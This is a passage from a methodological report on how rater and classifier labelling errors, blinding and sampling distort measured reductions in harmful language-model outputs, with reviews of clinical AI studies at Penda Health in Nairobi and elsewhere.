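Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem, because hospital databases also miss some illnesses and record others that patients never had. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* gives an example of two groups with true event rates of 10% and 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the measured ratio between the groups is 1.46 instead of 2, so a true reduction of 50% would be reported as about 31%. At the same specificity, a sensitivity of 0.80 would give 30%, so raising sensitivity to 0.90 recovers less than two of the missing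 20 percentage points.

Vaccine effectiveness is also a relative reduction, so simulations of vaccine studies are a close parallel. In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, missed cases caused almost no bias when specificity was perfect and sensitivity was equal in both groups. A specificity of 0.99 made the vaccine look noticeably less effective in every scenario.

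### What kappa reveals about the shrinkage

If two raters each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 and make their errors independently, kappa between them is about 0.46 when 10% of outputs are harmful. If only the prevalence changes, falling to 5%, kappa drops to about 0.33, while percent agreement rises slightly from 88% to 89%.

A reader can't work out from kappa how much labelling errors shrink a reported reduction. Two raters who recognise only 49% of harmful outputs but never flag a harmless one would also have a kappa of 0.46 at a harm rate of 10%. They would report the true reduction of 50%, while the other pair would report 30%. The share of outputs flagged differs between the two pairs (4.9% against 12.5%), but a reader needs to know the true harm rate to interpret that difference. To show how far a reported reduction can be trusted, a study should therefore estimate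 specificity, using outputs known to be harmless.

### Three aggregation rules, one set of outputs

Combining several raters changes the sensitivity and specificity of the final label. Suppose three raters, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, label the same outputs and make independent errors. If one flag is enough to label an output harmful, the combined label catches 99% of harmful outputs but also flags 14% of harmless ones. A majority rule catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.7%. Requiring all three flags catches only 51%, with almost no false flags.

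| Rule | Flagged before (true rate 10%) | Flagged after (true rate 5%) | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 12.5% | 8.8% | 30% |
| Any of three | 22.8% | 18.5% | 19% |
| Majority of three | 9.6% | 5.2% | 46% |
| All of three | 5.1% | 2.6% | 50% |

A cautious researcher might choose the any-flag rule to avoid missing harmful outputs, but it gives the smallest reduction. The unanimity rule gives the correct percentage reduction but halves the measured harm rate. A majority of three is reasonably accurate on both, so it is a good default, provided that the study chooses its rule before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a researcher could pick any figure between 19% and 50% from the same labels.

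These figures assume that the raters make errors independently. Suppose each of the three raters still has a specificity of about 0.95, and so labels about 5% of harmless outputs as harmful, but all three mislabel the same 2%, perhaps because they learned the same outdated guideline. Requiring a unanimous label can't remove these shared mistakes, so the reduction reported under that rule falls from 50% to about 36%.

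### When the safeguard changes the raters' errors

So far the errors have made a real improvement look smaller. If the raters' accuracy differs between the two sets of outputs, errors can also make it look as if there was an improvement when there was none.

A safeguard might leave the dangerous advice in an answer and add a disclaimer, a recommendation to see a doctor and a more careful tone. If raters find such answers reassuring, they may miss more of the harm. Suppose their sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60, specificity stays at 0.95, and 10% of outputs are harmful both before and after. The flagged rate falls from 12.5% to 10.5%, and the study reports a 16% reduction.

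The ranking of the aggregation rules changes when errors are unequal. With three independent raters whose sensitivity falls in this way, the any-flag rule produces a false reduction of only 2%, compared with 26% for the majority rule and 58% for unanimity. Unanimity was the most accurate rule when errors were equal, but it requires every rater to notice the harm, so small losses of attention compound across raters.

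Direct evidence about the effect of tone comes mainly from automated judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether these judges respond to superficial features of an answer, including apologies, citations and length. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that study as finding that apologetic language could flip the judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. Physicians may be much harder to sway than language models, since they can disregard an apology and check the clinical content, such as a drug dose.

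Tone and safety are also correlated in real answers, which makes them hard to separate. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026), answers with more hedging phrases had higher safety scores (a correlation of 0.68 across 876 answers). Each additional hedging phrase was associated with a score about 2.4 points higher on a 15-point scale. Models that hedge may well give safer advice, so the correlation is not evidence that anyone misjudged the answers.

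Sensitivity can also fall without any change in how raters react. Suppose half of the 200 harmful outputs are obvious, such as a tenfold overdose, and raters catch all of these. The other half are subtle, such as an interaction between two drugs, and raters catch 60%. Overall sensitivity is 0.80. A filter that blocks every obvious case and no subtle one halves the true number of harmful outputs, but sensitivity falls to 0.60 and the number raters catch falls from 160 to 60, a 62.5% reduction. The reported reduction is therefore too large even if specificity is perfect. This may be common, because the same cases are likely to be easy for both a filter and a busy physician.

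A researcher can look for unequal error by planting answers with known faults among the outputs. If half of the planted answers carry the safeguard's usual disclaimer, the share that raters catch in each half estimates their sensitivity with and without the disclaimer. Because a disclaimer might also make an answer less dangerous by sending the patient to a doctor, the planted faults should be ones that would stay dangerous despite a disclaimer, such as advice to double a dose tonight.

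### Blinding the raters

Raters who know which outputs came from the safeguarded system may expect to find less harm in them. Clinical researchers guard against the same problem by blinding the people who judge outcomes, so that they don't know which treatment each patient received.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Unblinded assessors found 18% fewer treatment failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. If a treatment had no effect, this difference in leniency would produce an apparent reduction in failures of about 21%.

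On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated relative risks by 22%, with a wide interval of 4% to 37%. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also calculated that reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would remove the bias. In a study of 400 outputs, that would be 12 labels, few enough to pass for ordinary disagreement between careful raters. A later review by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues (2025) also compared assessors within the same trials and estimated that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by about 29% on average.

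Moustgaard (2020), however, compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses and found no evidence that a lack of blinding changed the average result. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 drug trials and found that the estimated harms were the same on average whether or not the assessors were blinded, even for outcomes that required judgement.

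The difference in design probably explains much of the conflict. Comparing two assessors of the same patients isolates the effect of blinding, which comparisons between trials mix with everything else that differs between them. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) reviewed both kinds of evidence. It rates the comparisons within trials as moderate-certainty evidence that unblinded assessors overstate benefits, and the comparisons between trials as low-certainty evidence. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no effect across all outcomes pooled, but a large one for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. The latter result comes from the review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, so it is not independent support. There is a good case for hiding the system's name from labellers, since a harm label is a subjective yes-or-no outcome and hiding the name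 takes very little effort.

A harder problem is that raters may recognise the source of an output from its text. If half of the answers end with the same disclaimer, raters will soon guess where those answers came from. Removing the disclaimer would restore the blinding, but raters would then be judging answers that no user received. Researchers can measure how well the blinding worked by asking raters to guess the source of each output. The Bang index is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" counted as neither. A score of 0 means the guesses were no better than chance, and 1 means every guess was right. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, assessors' guesses scored 0.09 for patients who had received the active treatment and −0.10 for those who had not, both close to chance.

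### Mixing the outputs and watching for drift

Raters may become stricter during a long project as they learn what can go wrong, or more lenient as they tire. If they label all the earlier outputs in January and all the later ones in March, this drift cannot be distinguished from an effect of the safeguard. Suppose that raters wrongly flag 8% of harmless outputs in January and 5% in March, while sensitivity stays at 0.80 and the true harm rate stays at 10%. The flagged rate falls from 15.2% to 12.5%, an apparent reduction of about 18%.

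Mixing the two sets in random order solves most of this problem. Raters may still drift, but the drift affects both sets equally, and equal error can only make the reported reduction smaller. Philipp and colleagues randomised the order of the questions and their assignment to physicians. In a before-and-after study, giving both versions of an answer to the same rater, some weeks apart, also helps, because a strict rater is then strict with both. Having raters label a few dozen early outputs again at the end would show whether their standards had changed.

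Mixing old and new outputs can be difficult with a deployed system, because a hospital may have labelled last year's outputs before anyone thought of the safeguard. The researchers then have to relabel a sample of the old outputs alongside the new ones, under one rubric. Otherwise, small changes in wording may spoil the comparison. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested a language model judge with several sets of instructions that had the same meaning. Instructions that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently produced higher harm rates than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". It is unknown whether physicians are equally sensitive to wording, but researchers who relabel the old outputs don't need to find out.

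### The play of chance

Even perfect labels leave sampling error. Suppose raters find 20 harmful answers among 200 before a change and 10 among 200 after it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.5, and the standard error of its logarithm is

√(1/20 − 1/200 + 1/10 − 1/200) = √0.14 ≈ 0.37

The 95% interval for the ratio is 0.24 to 1.04, so the 50% reduction has an interval of about −4% to 76%. The data are compatible with a safeguard that removes three-quarters of the harm and with one that slightly increases it. Ten times as many outputs, with the same rates, would narrow the interval to 37–60%.

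Asking the same questions with and without the safeguard can also narrow the interval. Suppose that of 200 questions, 6 produce a harmful answer both times, 14 only without the safeguard and 4 only with it. The totals are again 20 harmful answers without the safeguard and 10 with it, but the interval is now about 10% to 72%, because questions that are equally dangerous both times no longer add noise.

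A larger sample does not correct labelling errors. With 20,000 outputs in each set and raters with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a true reduction of 50% would be reported as 30%, with an interval from 26% to 34%. This interval would exclude the true reduction because the usual calculation accounts only for variation in which outputs are sampled.

Outputs are not always independent. Ten answers about the same patient, for example, may share the same mistake, and treating them as ten separate cases makes the confidence interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample whole patients or whole questions when calculating the interval.

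### Correcting the rates with known error

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for screening tests that solves the formula for the flagged rate backwards:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, flagged rates of 12.5% and 8.75% become 7.5 / 0.75 = 10% and 3.75 / 0.75 = 5%, and the reduction is again 50%. If the errors are equal in both sets, the denominator cancels and the corrected reduction is

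(q₀ − q₁) / (q₀ − (1 − Sp))

The corrected reduction doesn't depend on sensitivity, but it does depend on specificity, which has to be known very precisely when harms are rare. Suppose the true rate falls from 2% to 1% and the flagged rate falls from 6.5% to 5.75%. Correcting the flagged rates with the right specificity, 0.95, gives the right reduction, 50%. Using 0.96 gives 30%, and using 0.94 gives 150%, which is impossible. Estimating a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 outputs already known to be harmless.

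Few studies have nearly that many. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often the reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments. An automated classifier marked pairs of comments as similar. It correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, giving an estimated specificity of 0.968, which is compatible with a true value from about 0.91 to 0.99. Whenever the classifier marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the correction gave a negative number, which had to be replaced with zero.

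Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected rate that accounts for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well as in the sample. They wrote the formula for automated judges, but it also applies to human raters if there is a better standard to check them against. For physicians, that standard would usually be a larger panel, which also makes errors.

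The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every set it is applied to. When they differ, correcting the rates can increase the error. In the example of the cautious tone, where harm stayed at 10% but sensitivity fell to 0.60, the raw labels gave a false reduction of 16%. Correcting both rates with the original sensitivity of 0.80 gives 10% and 7.3%, a false reduction of 27%.

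Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data when comparing two language models on biology questions, with a third model judging whether their answers were correct. The first model was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but the judge was much worse at recognising the first model's correct and incorrect answers. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put the first model 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the misleadingly narrow interval, but the new one ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

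Fiedler recommends publishing Se + Sp − 1 for each system, with an interval, and the difference between the two values. If the difference is clearly not zero, assuming the same error rates for both systems is indefensible. A difference close to zero is reassuring but not sufficient, since his comparison on mathematics questions passed this check and the shared correction still gave a wrong result. A study of a safeguard therefore needs to check its raters against a better standard on outputs from both before and after the change.

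### Estimating error without a known truth

Usually no better standard is available. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a way to estimate each rater's errors using only the pattern of agreement between raters. Their method is a latent-class model, which treats the true label as a hidden category. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority label, and estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity as if that guess were correct. It then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that each output is harmful, re-estimates the raters' errors from these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

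The probabilities are more informative than a majority vote, which would count every output flagged by two of three raters as fully harmful. With raters of the kind described above, such an output has an 86% chance of being harmful if the harm rate is 10%, a 74% chance if it is 5%, and only a 35% chance if it is 1%.

The method assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. Yes-or-no labels from three raters cannot show whether this is true. The raters can produce eight patterns of flags, whose shares give seven independent numbers, and the method estimates seven unknowns (the harm rate, three sensitivities and three specificities), so it will fit nearly any data perfectly. If all three raters share a false belief about a drug, the method will tend to count their agreement as evidence that the belief is true. It will also tend to misestimate the raters' accuracy if some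 harmful outputs are harder to recognise than others, because the raters will then miss the same ones.

Two raters can be enough if the harm rate differs between the earlier and later outputs but the raters' error rates stay the same. The two sets of outputs together then provide six numbers for estimating six unknowns. This method assumes that the safeguard did not change the raters' error rates, which is often in doubt.

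### Adjudication and random effects

In adjudication, two raters label every output and a third settles their disagreements, so the method relies on a person's judgement rather than the latent-class model's assumption. If the third rater is no better than the first two and judges independently, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, and a true reduction of 50% is reported as 46%. An adjudicator who was always right would raise this only to 49%. The remaining error comes from outputs that both raters labelled wrongly, which the adjudicator never sees because the raters agreed.

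The drawback is that one person's standard can decide a large share of the labels. In the part of the German study where two physicians rated each question, 2,770 of 18,000 answers had no majority. The tenth physician's ratings resolved 2,537 of these, or 14% of all the labels in that part. An adjudicator in a before-and-after study should be blinded too, because a slight preference can decide the label of a disputed output.

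Another approach leaves the disagreements in place and allows for them in the interval. A model with random effects treats the raters in a study as a sample from all the raters it might have recruited. In a common form, the log-odds that rater j flags output i are

μ + outputᵢ + raterⱼ + (β + slopeⱼ) × after

Here "after" is 1 for outputs collected with the safeguard and 0 for the others. Raterⱼ is rater j's general strictness, β is the average effect of the safeguard, and slopeⱼ is how far the effect for rater j differs from that average. Leaving out slopeⱼ would mean assuming that the safeguard looks equally helpful to every rater.

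Philipp and colleagues' intervals come from resampling questions while keeping the same ten physicians, so they describe the uncertainty for that panel only. Generalising to other physicians can widen an interval considerably. If three raters each label thousands of outputs and find reductions of 55%, 45% and 35%, the average is 45%, but a simple interval for raters in general runs from about 20% to 70%. Adding raters would narrow this interval, but adding outputs would barely change it. The model assumes that the raters resemble those to whom the result will apply, which is doubtful if they all work in one department. It also does not correct labelling errors, because its β describes what a typical rater would see, including any mistake that typical raters make.

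### Is disagreement always error?

Sensitivity and specificity are defined against a true label, and Lee and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume human disagreement is absent or already resolved. Many people who study harm labels would object that this assumption excludes the hardest part of the problem. When physicians disagree about a dilemma in which safety conflicts with the patient's wishes, neither side may have made a mistake. Calling the minority's labels "errors" treats a difference in values as a defect, and a latent-class model will estimate poor specificity for the minority.

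*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing a precise definition of a contested concept, such as safety, from measuring it. People can reasonably disagree about the definition, but once it is fixed, a label that departs from it is a measurement error. On this view, a physician who overlooks a tenfold overdose has made an error under any definition, while the two raters in the Hausa study who disagreed over garbled replies to emergencies were deciding something the rubric had left undefined.

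This works well where a rubric can settle the question. It is less convincing for judgements of severity, because no practical rubric can define how much risk is too much for every patient, and a rule written to force agreement may only hide the labellers' disagreement. If a panel of specialists writes the definition, the "true" label is still their opinion.

A reduction can be reported without settling the matter, by calculating it separately for each rater. Here is an invented example with three.

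| Rater | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative reduction | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 24% | 20% | 6 |
| Moderate | 12% | 6% | 50% | 6 |
| Lenient | 4% | 1% | 75% | 3 |

All three raters see an improvement, so a study can report one without deciding who is right about harm. A single summary figure would be much less informative. The average of the three reductions is 48%, but pooling all the labels gives 33% because the strict rater contributes most of the flags. With a larger panel, a study could report the distribution of reductions, for example the median and the range that covers most raters.

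Reporting by rater requires each rater to label enough outputs for a separate estimate. With 200 outputs in each set, a moderate rater's reduction could easily have the interval from −4% to 76% given above. Reporting by rater also doesn't remove labelling mistakes. The strict rater's flagged rates could have two explanations. She may hold a broader view of harm, one that includes problems the safeguard doesn't address. Or she may hold the same view as the moderate rater but flag many harmless answers through haste, in which case her mistakes lower the measured reduction from 50% to 20%.

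Asking an expert to relabel some of the outputs without seeing her first labels would help researchers distinguish hasty mistakes from the standard she consistently applies. Her considered judgement can then serve as the true label in the formulas for sensitivity and specificity, so researchers can correct for carelessness even if they reject the idea of one correct answer.

Sometimes raters will disagree even about whether harm rose or fell. If a safeguard makes a model refuse more medical questions, a rater who worries mainly about wrong doses will see harm fall, while one who counts unanswered emergencies as harm may see it rise. With a majority vote, the reported result would depend on which view more of the panel held.

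## Reductions reported in experiments and in deployed systems

The reductions in harmful outputs researchers have measured come from medicine and, in one case, general personal advice, and the labels used to measure them differ a great deal. No study appears to report a percentage fall in expert-flagged harm across medicine, law and finance together.

Two of the studies took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The clinics' software includes AI Consult, a tool that sends visit notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and returns advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical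 decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the advice an earlier version of the tool gave.

The other two studies were experiments outside the clinic. Wu and colleagues had American physicians work through the NOHARM cases with and without AI. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether safety instructions made a chatbot's advice less harmful (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025).

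| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Luettgau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Random half of clinicians got the tool | Review of past records | Randomised crossover on written cases | Randomised trial of chatbot instructions |
| Model | GPT-4o, early 2025 | GPT-4o, mid-2024 | GPT-5.4, April 2026 | GPT-4o, May 2024 version |
| Who labelled | 108 physicians | 30 Kenyan physicians | Automated judge using physicians' labels | Classifier trained on experts' labels |
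| Labels per item | 1, or 2 for a quarter of visits | 1, or 2 for a tenth of records | 3 per possible action | 2 or 3 per training example |
| Blinding | Raters did not know the group | None to the source of the advice | Physicians knew their arm | Automated labels |
| Agreement | Kappa 0.22 to 0.29 | In a supplement | 95.5% within a 3-point range | 96% accuracy, middle level left out |
| Result | 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) | 7.8% of advice harmful (6.5% to 9.3%) | Higher score with AI | No detectable effect |
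| Likely bias | Unclear, two opposing errors | Harm rate too high | Benefit too large | Effect may be hidden |

### Fewer flagged errors in Nairobi

AI Consult runs in the background and checks each section of the electronic record, such as the history or the prescription, when the clinician finishes it. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell, or a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The main comparison covers 1 March to 18 April 2025, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

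OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis, selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge a random sample of 5,666 visits using the written notes. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study concerned AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The error rates below were calculated from the published reductions and numbers of visits needed to avert one error.

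| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) | 0.26 |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) | 0.22 |

These intervals were calculated as if visits were independent, although each clinician contributed hundreds. The group with the tool also saw a larger share of its patients in one part of the city. When Korom and colleagues adjusted for the clinician, the clinic and the patient's age, sex and insurance, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors hardly changed (17% and 12%), but the reduction in history-taking errors shrank from 32% to 25%.

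The physicians agreed poorly, despite training by video call, worked examples of every score and regular sessions for questions. Korom and colleagues call the agreement "fair but not excellent". Rare errors can't explain the low agreement, because the physicians flagged a treatment error in about half of all visits. At that rate, a kappa of 0.22 means that two physicians gave the same answer about 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On the five-point scale, their treatment scores were within one point of each other in 67% of visits, compared with 52% if they had chosen scores at random.

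If the physicians had the same error rates in both groups, false flags have probably made the reported reductions too small, but the size of this effect can't be determined from kappa. Raters who flagged 65% of wrong diagnoses and passed 84% of sound ones would produce roughly the published flag rates and kappa for diagnosis, and the true reduction would then be about 31%. Raters who never flagged a sound diagnosis and missed about half of the wrong ones would produce roughly the same figures, and then the reported 16% would be correct.

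### Better care or better notes

The raters were not told which group each clinician was in, but the tool changed the notes they read. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the group without it.

A clinician might ask a mother whether her child has had convulsions, hear that he hasn't, and type nothing. A rater would then see a gap in the history. If AI Consult prompted the clinician to record the answer, the rater would see no gap, although the child's care would be the same. Gaps like this would be more common in the group without the tool, which would inflate the reported reduction in errors. History-taking, where the reduction was largest, is the most exposed to this bias. Prescriptions are less exposed because the record shows the drug itself, but raters could also fault a treatment plan for missing patient education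 that the clinician gave but didn't write down.

Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use the tool may have added to the problem. Managers told each clinician how often their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of such visits fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Clinicians can clear an alert by changing the treatment, but sometimes also by adding a sentence that changes the model's output. The reduction in treatment errors also grew over this time, from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, which is consistent with clinicians changing treatment more often or adding such sentences more often.

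Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than the length of the notes. Physicians, who never saw the tool's colours, found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where its last rating of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. But the physicians and the model read the same notes, so a note with little detail could have led to worse ratings from both. For the choice of tests, the colours did not predict the physicians' labels.

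One bias may instead have made the measured reduction too small. A clinician reported in the survey that better note-writing had spread to colleagues without the tool, which would make the groups more alike. Some improvement in diagnosis and treatment therefore seems likely, but its size is much less certain than the intervals suggest.

A physician at the clinic can find out things that a note leaves out. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used on-site physicians at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. The physicians then assessed the assisted and unassisted plans without knowing which was which. Because both plans were for the same patient, differences between patients cannot explain a difference in the ratings. The evaluation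 also used laboratory tests, which don't depend on a rater's opinion. For example, a malaria test can show whether a patient needed the malaria drug in the plan.

### Harmful advice and what clinicians did with it

The comparison at Penda gives a net figure, so it can't show how many errors the tool introduced. Agweyu and colleagues looked for such errors in 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. Penda recruited 30 Kenyan physicians as raters, who compared the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes, so they always knew which text was the model's. A second physician labelled a random tenth of the records without seeing the first physician's scores.

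The raters found harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%). They considered 37 of these a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. Clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 records and partly in 42 (58% in total). The raters also saw safety concerns in the clinicians' own first notes in 547 records (37%). The advice led clinicians to remove the risk fully in 67 of these records and partly in 51 (22% in total). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

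The labels may partly explain that conclusion. The researchers later audited the cases labelled as major and found that many were judgement calls. In most of them the model had left something out, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then keeps the existing plan appears to have adopted harmful advice, despite changing nothing, whereas helpful advice counts as followed only if the clinician changes the plan, which takes more effort.

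One rater gave 10 of the 37 major labels. No rater reviewed more than 120 records, so this rater labelled at least 8% of their records a major concern, compared with about 2% for the others. Each record had only one label, so no other rating could offset this rater's. A few strict raters could therefore have raised the harm rate noticeably.

Korom and colleagues report that Penda had previously checked 100 cases from the same version of the tool. Its quality team scored 99 of them (one had too little documentation) and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of advice was harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. Counting only the major concerns raises that chance to about 8%. Much of the gap between 7.8% and zero could therefore come from a different threshold for harm, though Penda's team was also judging its own organisation's product.

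### A higher score with AI assistance

In their randomised study, Wu and colleagues measured a score, although they present the result as harm reduction. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, producing 606 plans in total. They could use only conventional references for two cases, those references plus a chat interface to GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the remaining two. An automated judge matched each plan to the actions that experts had already labelled.

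The score is a severity-weighted version of F1, which Choi and colleagues used for filters. Here precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. A severe item has a weight of 24, a moderate one 8 and a mild one 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

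Scores were higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the conventional arm. This difference cannot be converted into a percentage fall in harm, and a higher score does not guarantee fewer severe errors. Suppose a case has one action whose omission would be severe, with a weight of 24, and four whose omission would be moderate, with a combined weight of 32. A physician who recommends only the first action has a recall of 24/56 and an F1 of 0.60. A physician who recommends only the other four has a recall of 32/56 and a higher F1 of 0.73, despite an omission that could cause severe harm.

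The labels probably also favour the AI-assisted physicians. Language models suggested the actions on the NOHARM menu, so a physician who uses one is more likely to name actions that earn credit. Wu and colleagues also found that their judge was very strict about omissions and often did not count actions that a plan implied but did not state. A physician who copies a model's list of follow-up instructions would therefore gain points for things that a colleague might do without writing them down.

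Physicians who used AI outperformed those who did not, and by a wider margin than the one between the assigned arms. Wu and colleagues rightly treat this result as exploratory, because physicians who choose to consult a chatbot may differ in skill or may consult it on different cases. They also warn that their scores and harm rates describe a selected set of cases, not how often clinical events occur.

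### Did the safety instructions fail?

Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight of the nine versions, the participants discussed their health, career or relationships, and in half of these the model had extra safety instructions. A classifier checked every message before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any flagged message. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one.

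The rate did not differ detectably between versions. The estimated effect of the safety instructions was 0.22 on the scale of the statistical model, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.77. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting has limited impact on how safe the advice is.

Twenty-two participants are too few to support that conclusion. If 11 of them had talked to the model with safety instructions and 11 to the model without, the ratio of the two rates would be 1, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 2.3. Instructions that halved the number of people exposed to harmful advice could easily produce such a result. The model did make slightly fewer suggestions per conversation when it had the instructions.

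Pareto, the company that recruited the experts, draws an even stronger lesson in *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*. It reports 22 affected participants with minimal instructions and about 22 with the safety instructions, but the institute's paper gives 22 as the total for the whole sample.

Labelling error could also have hidden an effect. The researchers trained the classifier on example answers that clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had graded from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). It was 96% accurate at separating levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4, and 70% accurate across all five levels. The first test left out level 2, where the decision is hardest, although the study counted level 2 and above as harmful. If the safety instructions mainly prevented mildly harmful advice, the classifier could have missed much of the improvement.

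The experts' own labels are also least certain at the line between safe and harmful, which falls between levels 1 and 2. Pareto reports that two experts graded each of the 6,707 examples, and that a third joined only when their grades differed by more than one level. A third expert therefore did not review examples that one expert put at level 1 and the other at level 2.

False flags are a smaller worry, because the researchers reviewed the flagged messages. Without this check, a classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless messages would have raised about 40 false alarms for every harmful message, which would have hidden any effect. But nobody reviewed the messages that the classifier passed, so 0.09% is a minimum, and Pareto can't rule out that harmful messages reached the participants.

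### From a harm label to an injury

An answer that an expert labels as harmful causes injury only if someone acts on it and the feared effect then occurs. Clinicians at Penda ignored 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations that Agweyu and colleagues counted. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the harmful cases and found no adverse outcome. This evidence is reassuring but weak. Even with perfect follow-up, no injuries in the 67 cases where clinicians followed the advice would be compatible with a true injury rate of 4%. The team could also have missed injuries, because nobody contacted the patients for the study and a patient who got worse might have gone to a different clinic.

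Korom and colleagues used the calls that Penda routinely makes to patients eight days after a visit. About 39% of patients answered. Of these, 3.8% in the group with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This relative reduction of about 12% is close to the reduction in treatment errors, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

Patients' behaviour after a visit can be a misleading measure of harm. Among patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medication, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. By this measure, appropriate prescribing would have looked more harmful. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A patient with a cold, for example, may be satisfied with an unnecessary antibiotic.

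*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later trial at Penda that was designed to measure outcomes. It covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

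WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is 1 minus the adjusted odds ratio. In the raw counts, failures were slightly more common with the tool. Adjustment can legitimately reverse a small difference, for instance if the clinicians with the tool saw sicker patients. But when the direction of an effect depends on the adjustment, anyone quoting the percentage should also give the raw counts.

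In the same trial, six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged that clinicians with the tool had made better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to WEMU. The University of Birmingham reported this finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. According to the trial's abstract, the tool was safe but did not reduce treatment failure, and any benefit is probably modest. Decisions could have improved without reducing treatment failure, since most patients in primary care recover even after a mistake.

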